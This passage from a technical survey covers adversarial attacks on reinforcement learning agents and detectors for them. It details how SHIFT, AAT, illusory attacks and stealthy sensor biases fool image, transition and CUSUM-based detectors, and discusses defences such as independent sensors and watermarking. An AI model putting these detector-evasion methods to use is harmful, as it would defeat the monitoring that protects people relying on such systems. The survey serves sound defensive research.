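where g is the gradient and H describes the curvature. Suppose the loss is 0.10, and the gradient predicts a rise to 0.15 after a small step. If the loss actually rises to 0.35, the extra 0.20 comes mainly from curvature. An attack that searches for a point where the policy is easily misled can leave this kind of trace even if the altered image looks like ordinary play.

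Korkmaz and Brown-Cohen tested the detector on Atari games and report that it remained effective against attacks optimised to avoid it. This is stronger evidence than a test against attackers who don't know about the detector. But they designed the attacks themselves, and the dropout detector had also withstood its first detector-aware attack before an attack with a better objective defeated it.

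The curvature score also cannot detect an unaltered frame taken from another moment in the game, because the loss around that frame is the same as when it shows the game's current state. A transition detector may flag the jump, as it did in the maze. The two methods could therefore complement each other, although an attacker who knew both could include both scores in the objective.

### The missing test for transition densities

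Nobody appears to have published a test of a detector based on the density of transitions against an attacker who knows the detector. Villanueva and colleagues tested random noise, and Majadas and colleagues tested a learned attack, but neither was adapted to the detector. Kazari and colleagues came closest, but their detector estimates the density of a teammate's actions rather than of transitions.

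A first version of the missing test would take little compute in small tasks. In Cart Pole, if the attacker considers 21 values within the attack budget for each of the four state variables, there are 194,481 false states to check at each step. The attacker would discard those that raise an alarm and show the agent the remaining one that leads to the worst action. The test could then compare how much reward the agent loses with and without the detector, at the same attack budget and a stated false-positive rate.

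Such a search finds the worst false state on the grid for a single step. It would miss attacks like the slow drift of the pole, in which the first false readings do no harm but give the attacker more options later. Finding those attacks would require training the attacker over whole episodes, with alarms either penalized or strictly limited.

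## Altered images that resemble ordinary game states

Most attacks on agents that act on images add faint noise to a frame without changing what it shows. An attacker can also replace the frame with a believable picture of a different situation. *Diffusion Guided Adversarial State Perturbations in Reinforcement Learning* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2025) introduces an attack of this kind, called SHIFT.

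### Noise and changed meaning

In one example, a simulated car approaches a crosswalk with pedestrians on it. Noise of up to 15/255 per pixel makes the camera image visibly grainy but leaves the pedestrians in place. SHIFT produces an image of the same street without the pedestrians, and the car drives on.

Erasing a pedestrian from an image can change it less, in Euclidean distance, than slightly altering every pixel. The agents in these experiments received grey images of 84 by 84 pixels. If brightness runs from 0 to 1, changing every pixel by 15/255 gives a distance of 4.9 from the original image. Erasing a pedestrian who covers 20 pixels, each differing from the road behind by 0.5, gives a distance of only 2.2.

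The frame with the empty crosswalk is also an ordinary picture, and the reference set may contain many like it. A detector that looks for unusual images would therefore miss the alteration. Better density estimates would not help, because even a model without the likelihood failures described earlier should give such a frame a high density.

### What the false frames have to satisfy

Sun and colleagues call a state valid if some policy could reach it from the start of the task. A false frame s̃ is realistic if it lies close to a valid state:

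min ‖s* − s̃‖ ≤ δ, over all valid states s*.

An altered image has changed in meaning if the valid game state nearest to it is not the true one. Noise usually doesn't change the meaning, because the valid state nearest to a noisy frame is normally the original frame.

The frame should also agree with recent history, meaning that its nearest valid state could follow the agent's last few observations. The final condition, faithfulness, limits the total distance between recent observations and the true states.

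According to Sun and colleagues, existing attacks achieve only two of three properties: changed meaning, agreement with history and faithfulness. Small noise achieves the last two. SHIFT comes in two versions that each give up one of them:

- SHIFT-O builds each false frame from the true history. The frame stays close to the real scene, but an object may vanish suddenly.
- SHIFT-I builds each false frame from the false history. The agent observes a consistent story that drifts away from reality, for instance one in which the car has already crossed the crosswalk.

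Both versions use a diffusion model, which generates an image by gradually removing noise. It learns from clean play to generate the next frame from the previous four time steps. The attack uses the agent's value estimates to steer the generator towards frames that cause bad actions, and an autoencoder trained on clean frames to steer it back towards realistic pictures. The attacker knows the policy, any defence, and the true state at every time step.

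### Loss of reward

The experiments covered four Atari games, the shooting game Doom and the driving simulator AirSim. Three of the five defences harden the agent during training. SA-DQN uses the penalty of Zhang and colleagues, WocaR-DQN adds an estimate of the worst-case reward, and CAR-DQN changes the error that training minimises. The other two, DP-DQN and DMBP, clean each observation with a diffusion model. The table gives average rewards over ten runs with an attack at every step, first for SHIFT-O and then for SHIFT-I:

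| Agent | Pong | Freeway | Doom | AirSim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, no attack | 21.0 | 34.1 | 75.4 | 40.3 |
| Ordinary | −21.0 / −21.0 | 1.2 / 12.2 | −354.0 / −318.0 | 9.8 / 6.2 |
| SA-DQN | −21.0 / −20.8 | 19.4 / 19.4 | −375.0 / −337.0 | 5.4 / 3.7 |
| WocaR-DQN | −21.0 / −21.0 | 20.2 / 20.2 | −299.6 / −310.0 | 5.2 / 5.1 |
| CAR-DQN | −20.8 / −21.0 | 10.2 / 15.0 | −335.0 / −336.0 | 0.9 / 0.6 |
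| DP-DQN | −20.6 / −21.0 | 21.8 / 10.6 | −116.4 / −303.0 | 18.8 / 4.8 |
| DMBP | −14.0 / −20.6 | 22.0 / 19.2 | −184.8 / −302.0 | 20.8 / 6.2 |

In the other two Atari games, BankHeist and RoadRunner, no agent kept more than about 8% of the normal reward.

Freeway scores need a different baseline because an agent that always moves forward across the busy road, whatever the screen shows, earns about 21. Several defended agents scored close to that under attack, so their observations had become almost useless. SHIFT-I lowered DP-DQN's score to 10.6, about half of what an agent earns by always moving forward.

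SHIFT can also attack only the quarter of steps where the choice of action matters most. SHIFT-O then did much less damage to DP-DQN, which scored 28.0 in Freeway and 64.0 in Doom. SHIFT-I still lowered those scores to 7.4 and −252.0. But SHIFT-I alters more than a quarter of the frames, because between attacks it stops steering the agent towards bad actions but keeps generating false frames consistent with the earlier ones.

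Each false frame took about 0.2 seconds to generate on a desktop graphics card. Sun and colleagues consider this fast enough for real-time attacks, though not against an agent that makes more than five decisions per second on similar hardware.

### Why cleaning fails against a plausible frame

DP-DQN comes from *Belief-Enriched Pessimistic Q-Learning against Adversarial State Perturbations*, written by two of the researchers who later built SHIFT. The defence adds a little noise to each new frame, then uses its diffusion model to remove noise. This tends to move an invalid frame back to a valid one nearby. The defence repeats the process several times so that the agent can consider the worst case among several possible true frames when it chooses an action.

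This worked well against noise. With a budget of 15/255, an attacker trained by reinforcement learning lowered an ordinary agent's score to −21 in Pong and 0 in Freeway, while DP-DQN kept 19.3 and 28.8. Cleaning did most of the work in Pong, since an ordinary agent with cleaned frames still scored 18.8. The cost was a somewhat lower score without any attack, 19.9 instead of 21 in Pong and 28.8 instead of 34 in Freeway. (A version with a faster diffusion model lost less.)

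SHIFT defeats the cleaning step because its false frames are already close to valid ones. If a false frame shows an empty crosswalk, removing noise from it still leaves the crosswalk empty.

DMBP also uses past observations to reconstruct the true state. This can help against SHIFT-O, where some of those observations may still be true. Under SHIFT-I, the past observations are false too and support the false frame. The results fit this explanation, because DMBP kept about half of the normal reward against SHIFT-O in AirSim but only 15% against SHIFT-I.

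### Detection measurements for SHIFT

Sun and colleagues compared several attacks on DP-DQN in Freeway. The reconstruction error comes from the autoencoder. Movement is the Wasserstein distance between consecutive frames, which measures how much brightness has to move, and how far, to turn one frame into the next. Two alarms monitored this movement. One required three consecutive values far above the clean median, and the other was a CUSUM test. They agreed on every attack:

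| Attack | Reward | Actions changed | Reconstruction error | Movement (×10⁻³) | Alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient noise (PGD), 1/255 | 30.0 | 3.5% | 3.45 | 0.81 | No |
| Gradient noise (PGD), 15/255 | 29.0 | 3.2% | 4.36 | 1.63 | Yes |
| Noise against the best action (MinBest), 1/255 | 30.2 | 3.7% | 3.45 | 0.88 | Yes |
| Rotation by 1 degree | 27.2 | 26.9% | 6.41 | 0.80 | No |
| SHIFT-O | 21.8 | 22.8% | 1.02 | 0.89 | No |
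| SHIFT-I | 10.6 | 51.4% | 1.05 | 0.84 | No |

The autoencoder used to measure SHIFT's reconstruction errors also guided the attack, which partly explains why the errors are low. They show that SHIFT can evade a detector used to guide it, but a different detector might give other results.

SHIFT's frames may even have lower errors than clean frames, and so score as more normal than real play. The table has no row for clean frames, but noise of 1/255 moves a frame by at most 0.33 if brightness runs from 0 to 1. Unless the autoencoder greatly magnifies changes that small, clean frames must have errors of around 3 as well. An alarm for errors that are too small, like the second running total in Kazari and colleagues' CUSUM, might catch SHIFT's frames until the attacker adjusted the guidance.

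The movement alarms are a weak test. Rotating every frame by the same angle hardly changes the movement between frames, so the rotation didn't set them off either. MinBest set off both alarms and SHIFT-O set off neither, even though their average movement was almost the same. The published results give only a yes or no for each attack, not a detection rate, so they don't show how close SHIFT came to setting off an alarm.

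Another test used DIRE, a method for recognising images made by diffusion models. DIRE passes an image through such a model and measures how much it changes, since generated images usually change less than real ones. A classifier trained on this measure flagged 97.6% of ordinary generated frames in Pong and 95.5% in Freeway, but only 3% to 5% of SHIFT's frames. Sun and colleagues suspect that steering towards bad actions makes SHIFT's frames change as much as real ones. They call the test an initial investigation, and a classifier trained on SHIFT's own frames might do better.

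### Planned noise and two image detectors

He, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Advantage-based Temporal Attack in Reinforcement Learning*, also used small noise but planned it over time. Their attack, AAT, uses a transformer network to choose each change based on earlier states and changes, so that together the changes lower the total reward. AAT reduced one agent's score in the game Breakout from 356 to 7 with access to the policy, and to 28 without it.

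They gave two detectors 1,000 altered states from each attack. EPS-AD compares inputs with natural ones using a score based on how they respond to added noise. LR, or layer regression, uses the fact that an attack affects some layers of a network more than others. The table gives detection rates for AAT, with EPS-AD's rates for the fast gradient sign method as a comparison:

| Game | Fast gradient sign, EPS-AD | AAT, EPS-AD | AAT, LR |
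|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 0.83 | 0.45 | 0.35 |
| Seaquest | 0.87 | 0.43 | 0.39 |
| Qbert | 0.79 | 0.47 | 0.42 |

AAT was not always the hardest attack to detect. EPS-AD's rate for a rival attack called PIA was 0.44 in both Pong and Qbert.

In describing the test, He and colleagues do not say whether they fitted the detectors to game frames, and they report no false-positive rate. If the detector that caught 45% of the altered frames in Pong also flagged 40% of clean ones, its balanced accuracy would be only 0.53. The comparison between attacks is more informative if each detector used the same threshold throughout.

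Cleaning helped more against AAT than against SHIFT. In Pong, four agents attacked with AAT scored about −20 without a defence and between 4.5 and 7.1 with MimicDiffusion, another diffusion-based cleaner. Even a median filter, which replaces each pixel with the median of its surroundings, raised the scores to between 3.0 and 4.3. The comparison is rough because the SHIFT experiments used different agents and cleaners. Still, it fits the view that cleaning removes noise but doesn't undo changes to the scene.

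### What a full transition might reveal

Villanueva and colleagues' detector scores the state, the action and the next state together. None of the detectors in the two studies did this, so the results are evidence against checks on single images and on movement between frames, but the studies did not test transition densities.

A transition detector has the best chance against SHIFT-O, because pedestrians who vanish between two frames resemble the impossible move in the maze. When SHIFT-O attacks only some steps, the pedestrians may reappear just as suddenly. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that an agent with enough knowledge of its environment might detect such jumps.

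SHIFT-I avoids most jumps, but it ignores the agent's last action when it generates an attack frame, which gives it more freedom to choose a harmful one. The agent may brake the car and then see a frame that would normally follow acceleration. A detector that includes the action could flag this mismatch, although including the action added little in the experiments on transition irreversibility.

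The conditions for a false frame are also easier to meet than a density threshold. A next state agrees with history if it is possible, however unlikely, and a state is valid if any policy could reach it. A density detector fitted to one policy's experience would flag many frames that meet both conditions but are very rare in that experience. SHIFT's generator learned from a trained policy with some exploration, so its frames may be more typical than the conditions require.

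Rewards could provide further evidence. If the false frames in Pong show a rally continuing while a reward of −1 arrives for a lost point, the reward contradicts the frames. But this evidence comes only after the attack has done harm, and some agents receive no reward signal after training. DP-DQN, for example, assumes that the agent has access to true rewards only during training.

The density is also hard to estimate. Two frames of 84 by 84 pixels contain 14,112 numbers, and in a driving scene the camera's motion changes far more pixels than a pedestrian's disappearance does. It may be better to estimate the density from the policy network's features, as MDX does.

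An attacker could respond by including the transition score in the guidance, just as SHIFT already includes the autoencoder's error. Giving the generator the last action as an input again would remove one source of mismatch, though it might also make the attack less harmful. If the false transitions matched the clean statistics exactly, no density estimate could distinguish them from real ones. Sun and colleagues note that even then, a single true frame would expose a false sequence that had drifted far from the real game state, so a second camera that the attacker can't alter could still help.

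## Attacks that leave the observed statistics unchanged

Every detector described so far compares what the agent observes with a record of clean experience. An attacker who knows the environment well can defeat this comparison by inventing observations that occur with the same frequency and in the same order as real ones. Franzmeyer, McAleer and colleagues (2022), in *Illusory Attacks*, formally defined this aim and tested attacks built on it. Unlike a detector-aware attack, which avoids one particular detector, an illusory attack is meant to evade every detector that relies on the same observations.

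### A limit on whole histories

The definition concerns the agent's history, the full sequence of observations and actions in an episode. Let P be the distribution of histories without an attack and Q their distribution under attack. An ε-illusory attack minimises the agent's expected total reward, subject to

KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(h) log [P(h)/Q(h)] ≤ ε,

where the sum covers all histories h. The logarithms in this section are natural. An attack with ε = 0 is a perfect illusory attack. It alters some observations, but every history remains exactly as likely as before.

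A perfect illusory attack must produce histories with the same frequencies as in clean play, whereas an attack budget restricts the size of each change. The attack can change an observation by any amount as long as the histories keep those frequencies, but even a tiny change violates this requirement if it produces a history that never occurs in clean play.

### Equal frequencies, wrong observations

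Franzmeyer and colleagues illustrate the idea with a task that lasts one step. The environment starts in state A with probability 1/3 or in state B with probability 2/3. The agent observes the state and chooses one of two actions. The average rewards given in the paper, 1 without an attack and 1/6 under a perfect illusory attack, imply that the right action pays 2 in state A and 1/2 in state B, if a wrong action pays nothing. (If both states paid 1, the attack would leave an average of 1/3.)

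The perfect attack always misreports state A and misreports state B half of the time:

| True state | Observed state | Probability | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | B | 1/3 | 0 |
| B | A | 1/3 | 0 |
| B | B | 1/3 | 1/2 |

The agent observes A in one-third of episodes and B in two-thirds, exactly as it would without an attack. Two-thirds of these observations are false.

An attacker who ignored detection would misreport the state every time and reduce the reward to 0. The agent would then observe A in two-thirds of episodes, and the KL divergence would be 0.231. If the attacker instead misreported state B three-quarters of the time, both observations would be equally common, the divergence would be 0.057, and the average reward would be 1/12. Taking half of the agent's remaining reward therefore produces only about a quarter of the divergence that taking all of it does.

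In the paper's run of this example, the attack algorithm kept the measured divergence below ε. This limit no longer constrained the attack once ε reached about 0.11, less than half of 0.231. With base-10 logarithms, 0.231 would become 0.100, which could explain most of the difference.

### A ceiling for every detector

A detector turns a history into one of two answers, alarm or no alarm. No processing of the history can increase the KL divergence between clean and attacked data, so the divergence limits how well any detector can perform. Let α be the share of clean episodes with an alarm and β the share of attacked episodes without one. The bound is

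d(α,β) = α log[α/(1 − β)] + (1 − α) log[(1 − α)/β] ≤ KL(P‖Q).

Suppose the divergence is 0.1 and the detector raises a false alarm in 5% of clean episodes. A detection rate of 20% gives d = 0.094, which the bound allows. A rate of 25% gives 0.144, which it rules out. The ceiling is just under 21%. The table gives the ceiling for several divergences:

| KL divergence | Highest detection rate with 5% false alarms | Highest detection rate with 1% false alarms |
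|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 1% |
| 0.01 | 9% | 3% |
| 0.1 | 21% | 13% |
| 1 | 71% | 65% |

These are upper limits, and a real detector may do much worse.

Divergences add up over independent episodes. Ten episodes with a divergence of 0.1 each total 1, so a detector that examines them together could catch the attack up to 71% of the time with 5% false alarms. Over a hundred episodes, that upper limit is above 99.9%. A small positive ε therefore protects an attacker for a limited time, which may be enough if the attacker needs only one crash.

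Rani and Franceschetti reach a similar conclusion from the defender's side. They guarantee detection over a long run unless the attacker's model is perfect. The guarantee also holds when the attack starts some finite time after the detector does, and with a slight change to the detector, they extend it to attacks that vary over time.

With ε = 0, waiting does not help. The bound then forces the detection rate to equal the false-positive rate at every threshold, so the AUROC is 0.5. (Franzmeyer and colleagues write that both error rates are then one half, but this is only one possibility. A detector that never raises an alarm has no false alarms and misses every attack.)

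Better density estimation cannot change this result. Even an exact estimate of P would give attacked and clean histories the same distribution of scores, because both come from P. The same applies to typicality tests, policy features and CUSUM totals, since all are computed from the history. In the maze, storing transitions revealed an attack that storing single states had missed, but a perfect illusory attack preserves transition frequencies too.

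The direction of the divergence matters when ε is small but not zero. Suppose 5% of attacked episodes contain an impossible move and the rest look like clean ones. KL(Q‖P) is infinite, but KL(P‖Q) is only 0.051, even though a transition detector could catch that 5% with no false alarms. The definition therefore allows the attacker an occasional obvious error.

### A simulated episode in place of the real one

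For longer tasks, Franzmeyer and colleagues construct perfect attacks from a symmetry in the starting states. In cart-pole, a one-degree lean to the left is as likely at the start as one to the right. If the pole leans left, the attacker reports an equal lean to the right. From then on, the attacker ignores the real pole and runs a simulation from the false start, using the agent's actions.

The attack needs no training. It shows the agent a simulated pole in place of the real one. When the agent pushes right, the simulated pole straightens up, but the real pole, already leaning left, falls further to the left. Every reported transition obeys the physics, and the false starting states have the same distribution as the real ones.

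The guarantee covers observations and actions but not the length of the episode. In these experiments, clean cart-pole episodes lasted 500 steps, while those under the perfect attack ended after about 30. If the detector also receives the signal that the episode has ended, it can recognise the attack when an episode stops while the pole appears upright, but only after the real pole has fallen.

### Learned attacks and one detector

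Franzmeyer and colleagues also trained ε-illusory attacks by reinforcement learning. The divergence between long histories is hard to estimate for the same reason that a density in many dimensions is, so in practice they use a simpler penalty, the squared distance between each false observation and the one that should have followed the previous false observation. The algorithm raises the weight on this penalty whenever the penalty's average over the last 50 steps is too high.

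The experiments used cart-pole, a pendulum, and two simulated robots, the one-legged Hopper and the two-legged HalfCheetah. The detector was PEDM, the ensemble of prediction networks that later did best in *OOD-RL-Bench*, combined with a CUSUM test set to raise a false alarm in 3% of clean episodes. The comparison attack is the one that Zhang, Chen and colleagues trained to minimise reward without regard to detection. It and the learned illusory attack had the same budget of 0.2 in normalised units. The table gives average rewards, with the share of episodes that raised an alarm in brackets:

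| Task | No attack | Reward-minimising attack | Learned illusory attack | Perfect illusory attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | −189 (3.2%) | −1,387 (100%) | −980 (3.6%) | −1,205 (3.0%) |
| Cart-pole | 500 (3.2%) | 9 (100%) | 11 (3.7%) | 30 (3.1%) |
| HalfCheetah | 2,595 (3.1%) | −1,644 (100%) | −241 (0%) | 6 (2.9%) |
| Hopper | 958 (2.8%) | −762 (95.6%) | −261 (1.6%) | 679 (3.1%) |

The perfect attacks raised alarms about as often as clean episodes did, as the theory predicts. Their damage varied widely. In Hopper, the agent kept 71% of its normal reward even though all its observations came from a simulation.

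With a smaller budget of 0.05, PEDM still detected the reward-minimising attack in 76% to 100% of episodes, depending on the task. At the same budget, the learned illusory attack raised alarms in at most 1.5% of episodes but still reduced the cart-pole reward from 500 to 13.

The learned attacks changed the statistics. In HalfCheetah, unaltered observations would have set off about 31 alarms in the 1,000 test episodes, but the attack set off none. The altered observations were probably more predictable than real ones because training penalised any distance from the prediction. An alarm for unusually low scores might therefore catch this attack, and might also catch SHIFT.

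The detection rates also depend on the detector, since Franzmeyer and colleagues set the limit for each learned attack according to how sensitive PEDM was in that task. These simulators add no randomness after the start of an episode, so a detector with an exact copy of the physics could flag any observation that differed from its predictions.

The paper also reports scores adjusted for detection, which count an attack as a complete failure in any episode where the detector raises an alarm. This assumes the alarm comes early enough to prevent the damage. Under the reward-minimising attack, a cart-pole episode lasted only nine steps, so an operator would have had almost no time to respond.

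### Ten people and short videos

Franzmeyer and colleagues then tested whether people could recognise the attacks. Ten university students first watched a video of normal behaviour. They then judged whether the system in each of 42 short clips was the same as in the first video. The pendulum clips lasted 100 frames and the cart-pole clips only 10. The table gives the share of clips that participants judged to be different:

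| Clips | Pendulum | Cart-pole |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 31.5% | 37.0% |
| Reward-minimising attack | 96.3% | 66.7% |
| Learned illusory attack | 37.0% | 27.7% |

Participants rejected about a third of the clean clips, so many of their answers were close to guesses. The difference between clean and illusory clips was not statistically significant, but with ten participants the study could easily have missed a moderate difference. The illusory clips also came from a version of the attack with an extra penalty on large deviations.

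### Damage and detection delay

Russo and Proutiere (2021) had already studied the trade-off between damage and detection for attacks on actions in *Balancing detectability and performance of attacks on the control channel*. Their attacker changes the agent's action before it reaches the environment. The agent observes the true states but does not know which action was carried out.

They measure detectability by the information rate I, the average KL divergence per step between the distribution of the next state under attack and the distribution the agent expects. They use the direction KL(attacked‖clean), so a single impossible transition makes the rate infinite. If the detector must run for at least T steps on average between false alarms, the average detection delay in the worst case is at least about

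ln(T)/I

steps when T is large. CUSUM reaches this limit if it uses the exact likelihood ratio of the attack. With T = 10,000, an attack with a rate of 0.56 allows detection after about 16 steps, and one with a rate of 0.21 after about 44.

Russo and Proutiere tested this on an inventory problem, in which the agent orders stock for a warehouse with uncertain demand. One attack limited how far it changed each order, and another limited the information rate to 0.21. The two attacks caused the agent similar losses, but the rate-limited one took about three times as long to detect, so limiting the size of each change had not made the first attack stealthy.

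Attackers can make an attack harder to detect, without reducing the damage, by making it random. Suppose the next state has a Gaussian distribution with mean 0 and variance 1 when there is no attack, and the agent's loss is the square of the state. A constant push of 1 raises the expected loss from 1 to 2 and has a divergence of 0.5. A random Gaussian push with mean 0 and variance 1 raises the expected loss by the same amount, but its divergence is only ½(2 − 1 − ln 2) = 0.153, so by the delay formula it takes more than three times as long to detect. Russo and Proutiere prove more generally that, in linear systems with Gaussian noise, the best random attack always achieves a better balance between loss and detectability than the best deterministic one.

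Their framework can also help a defender. For any given loss of average reward, a linear program finds the attack that minimizes an upper bound on the information rate. An operator could run this program for several policies and choose one that is hard to damage without detection.

### Sensor biases in linear systems

An attacker who can only add a bias to real measurements has less freedom than one who can replace them. Zhou and Hu (2026), in *Optimal Design of Stealthy Attacks in Partially Observed Linear Systems*, analyse this case for continuous-time systems. The agent receives noisy measurements and estimates the state with a Kalman–Bucy filter, the standard method for linear systems with Gaussian noise. The detector examines the innovation, the difference between each new measurement and the filter's prediction. Without an attack, the innovation is pure noise.

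Let H be the matrix that turns states into measurements, τ the attacker's bias, and Δ the error that the attack has caused in the agent's estimate. The attack adds a drift of HΔ + τ to the innovation. Zhou and Hu measure detectability by the expected log-likelihood ratio,

S = ½ E ∫ (HΔ + τ)ᵀ N⁻¹ (HΔ + τ) dt,

where N is the covariance of the measurement noise. For the attack to be invisible, the bias must cancel the drift exactly at every moment.

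An attack that only adds a bias fixed in advance cannot leave the observed statistics unchanged. At the start, the attack has caused no error in the agent's estimate, so only a zero bias leaves no drift. A zero bias causes no error, so the same reasoning applies at the next moment, and the bias must stay at zero.

An attacker who can also push the real system has more options. Suppose the state is a drone's position, measured directly, and the attacker pushes the drone sideways at 0.1 metres per second. If the attacker subtracts 0.1 metres from the reading for every second that has passed, the innovation remains pure noise, even though the drone is a metre off course after ten seconds. Some pushes require no false readings because they affect only parts of the state that the sensors do not measure.

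This result does not contradict the perfect illusory attacks. Zhou and Hu's attacker adds a bias to a real measurement that still reflects the true state, whereas Franzmeyer and colleagues' attacker replaces the measurement with a simulation's output. Even a bias that is detectable in principle may be too small to detect in a short run.

In Zhou and Hu's simulations, the optimised attacks did more damage than random noise or a sine wave while keeping S lower. This comparison is weak because neither alternative was designed to be stealthy. The experiments also computed S without running a detector. An attacker who adapted the attack to incoming measurements did more damage than one who fixed it in advance. Zhou and Hu also let a defender who knew the previous attack adjust the controller, and then the attacker optimised again. Over repeated rounds, the size of the attack and the defender's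 costs kept rising.

### A detectability penalty against a world-model agent

In *CIVA*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) applied a simplified illusory attack to DreamerV3, an agent that combines past images into an internal state and learns to predict how that state will develop. They used this attack as a baseline for their own, which limits its changes to a few image patterns that strongly affect the agent's value estimate. Both attacks could change each pixel by up to 24/255.

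The illusory baseline penalises the distance between the altered frame and a predicted clean frame. It therefore checks one frame at a time and does not limit the divergence between histories. As printed, its formula also has the wrong sign, because minimising it would steer the agent towards better actions. This may be only a misprint, since the agent's reward did fall:

| Task | Reward lost, illusory baseline | Reward lost, CIVA | Flicker, illusory baseline | Flicker, CIVA |
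|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walking robot | 16.5% | 26.1% | 10.97 | 0.65 |
| Pong | 23.8% | 85.7% | 9.57 | 0.39 |
| Crafter (a survival game) | 19.8% | 29.7% | 19.99 | 0.27 |

Flicker is the average change in the added noise from one frame to the next, on the 0–255 brightness scale. The baseline's high flicker is a poor match for an attack meant to preserve the normal sequence of observations. Wang and colleagues ran each attack for only five episodes per task and tested no detector. Their results are evidence about this per-frame penalty but indicate little about how well a true illusory attack would work against such an agent.

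### What the attacker needs

A perfect illusory attack requires an accurate model of the environment, control over every observation the agent receives, and knowledge of the agent's actions. The environment must also contain some randomness. If every episode started in the same state and followed fixed physics, each sequence of actions would have only one possible sequence of observations, so any false observation would be detectable. In the cart-pole attack, the only randomness the attacker uses comes from the random starting state.

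Franzmeyer and colleagues also assume that the agent receives no independent reward during deployment. In the one-step example, a reward of 0 after an apparently correct action would reveal the attack immediately.

An undetectable attack can still leave the agent some useful information. In the one-step example, an agent that knew the attack could do the opposite of what each observation suggested and earn an average of 5/6 instead of 1/6, although the same policy would earn nothing without an attack. *Provably Invincible Adversarial Attacks on Reinforcement Learning Systems* (Lu, 2025) proposes random attacks designed to prevent such a reversal. These attacks hide the environment's true transition probabilities from an agent during training, and Lu extends the idea to observations of the state.

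In the one-step example, an attacker could report A with probability 1/3 and B with probability 2/3, whatever the true state. The frequencies would again be normal, but the observations would contain no information about the state. An agent that trusted them would earn 4/9, more than under the illusory attack. An agent that knew about the attack could earn at most 2/3, by always choosing the action that is right in state A.

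The bound no longer applies if the defender adds evidence that the attacker does not control. Suppose a separate sensor in the one-step task identifies the true state 90% of the time. Without an attack, it agrees with the main observation in 90% of episodes. Under the perfect illusory attack, the main observations have the same statistics as before, but agreement falls to 37%. Raising an alarm at every disagreement would detect 63% of attacked episodes and give false alarms in 10% of clean ones.

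Protecting the existing sensor is another option. Franzmeyer and colleagues recommend hardening the channels that deliver observations, and Zhou and Hu mention sensor watermarking, which adds a known signal to the readings so that the receiver can check their origin. Even an attacker with a perfect model of the environment could not secretly replace real readings with simulated ones without reproducing that signal.

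## When the environment or the policy changes

A reference set records experience from one environment under one policy. If either changes, clean experience can differ enough from the reference set to trigger false alarms. Data whose distribution changes over time are called non-stationary. Markets, which motivated Villanueva and colleagues' detector, are a typical source of such data.

### Which part of the density changes

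With the reward included, the density of a transition has four factors:

p(s, a, s′, r) = p(s) π(a|s) p(s′|s,a) p(r|s,a,s′).

They describe how often the agent is in state s, how it chooses its action, how the environment responds, and what reward follows.

A change in the environment alters one of the last two factors. A heavier pole, for example, changes p(s′|s,a). The first factor usually changes too, because the same policy now leads the agent to different states. *Detecting Model Drifts in Non-Stationary Environment Using Edit Operation Measures* (Lee and Shim, 2025) lists healthcare, robotics and finance as fields where transition probabilities or rewards may change over time.

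A policy update changes π(a|s) at once and p(s) soon afterwards. Suppose further training teaches the cart-pole agent to balance the pole half a unit further to the right. The physics hasn't changed and the agent may perform better, but its transitions now fall where the reference set has few points.

A missed attack alters p(s) for a while, even after it stops. In the earlier example with five stored angles, the true angle was −1 degree, the agent observed 2 degrees, and the detector raised no alarm. Suppose the wrong push lets the pole fall to −3 degrees, and the attacker then stops. The true reading of −3 scores 2.81, above the threshold of 2.39, so the detector flags it even though it is correct.

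The table compares these changes with an ongoing attack. It describes the recorded data, in which the attacker's false observations replace the true states.

| Event | States visited | Choice of action | Next state | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heavier pole | Changes later | Same | Changes | Same |
| New reward rule | Same | Same | Same | Changes |
| Policy update | Changes later | Changes | Same | Same |
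| After a missed attack | Changes | Same | Same | Same |
| Attack in progress | Often changes | Same | Changes | May change |

The anomaly score is −log p, so it is the sum of one term for each factor of p. The score rises by 3 whether a new policy adds 3 to the action term or a heavier pole adds 3 to the next-state term, and the alarm does not show which term increased.

A detector that reported the four terms separately could distinguish a policy update from a heavier pole, but not a heavier pole from an attack, because both mainly change which next state follows a given state and action. Majadas and colleagues' change-point formulation has the same ambiguity.

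Another common distinction is between sensory changes, which affect only the observations, and semantic changes, which affect the dynamics. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025), a review, gives examples of both: an agent trained by day that has to operate at night faces a sensory change, while a different coefficient of friction on the tyres is a semantic change. An observation attack is also a sensory change, so classifying a change as sensory does not distinguish an attack from a natural change such as nightfall.

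Detectors have rarely been tested on policy updates. *OOD-RL-Bench* never retrained its agent, so its results on gradual drift and regime switches cover only changes in the physics or the recording.

### Noise that is correlated over time

Many tests of detectors add independent noise at every step or make a constant change, such as stronger gravity. Dust on a robot's camera lens instead causes similar errors in many consecutive readings. Nasvytis and colleagues study such errors in *Rethinking Out-of-Distribution Detection for Reinforcement Learning*, which introduced DEXTER.

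They generate the noise with an autoregressive model,

Yₜ = φYₜ₋₁ + εₜ,

where εₜ is a new random number at each step and φ determines how much of the previous noise remains. A second version replaces Yₜ₋₁ with Yₜ₋₂, so that the noise resembles its value two steps earlier. Their illustrations use φ = 0.95.

The agents learned with independent noise, at levels that reduced their reward by about 1%, 25% or 50%. At a random moment in each test episode, the noise became correlated but kept the same magnitude, so the detector had to identify the change from the order of the disturbances rather than their size.

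In the simplest test, the true state is constant, the observation consists only of noise, and the change is that independent noise becomes correlated over time. A single reading has the same distribution before and after the change, so a detector that scores single readings has an AUROC of 0.5. Predicting the next reading from the current one may not help either. With independent noise, the best prediction is always the average, and the errors from that prediction keep the same distribution after the change. PEDM, the ensemble of prediction networks that did best in the 2026 benchmark, had AUROCs of 0.51 and 0.50 in this test.

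Several readings together do contain evidence of the correlation. If the noise has a variance of 1, the average of ten consecutive readings has a standard deviation of 0.32 when the noise is independent and 0.92 when φ = 0.95, because consecutive correlated errors tend to be in the same direction and cancel less. The average is more than 0.62 from zero in 5% of windows with independent noise and in about 50% of windows with correlated noise.

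DEXTER uses windows of ten steps and computes hundreds of statistics for each state variable, such as the median, the number of peaks and the correlation between readings a few steps apart. It then scores these statistics with an isolation forest, which repeatedly splits the data at random values and treats a point as abnormal if it is isolated after few splits. DEXTER trains one forest per state variable and averages their scores.

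In the noise-only test, DEXTER's AUROC was 0.89 for one-step correlation and 0.83 for two-step correlation. OCD, the better of two change-point detectors from statistics, scored 0.79 and 0.77. With CUSUM and a target of false alarms in 1% of episodes, DEXTER raised an alarm after an average of 20 and 28 steps, respectively, while PEDM averaged 200 steps, the value recorded for an episode without an alarm.

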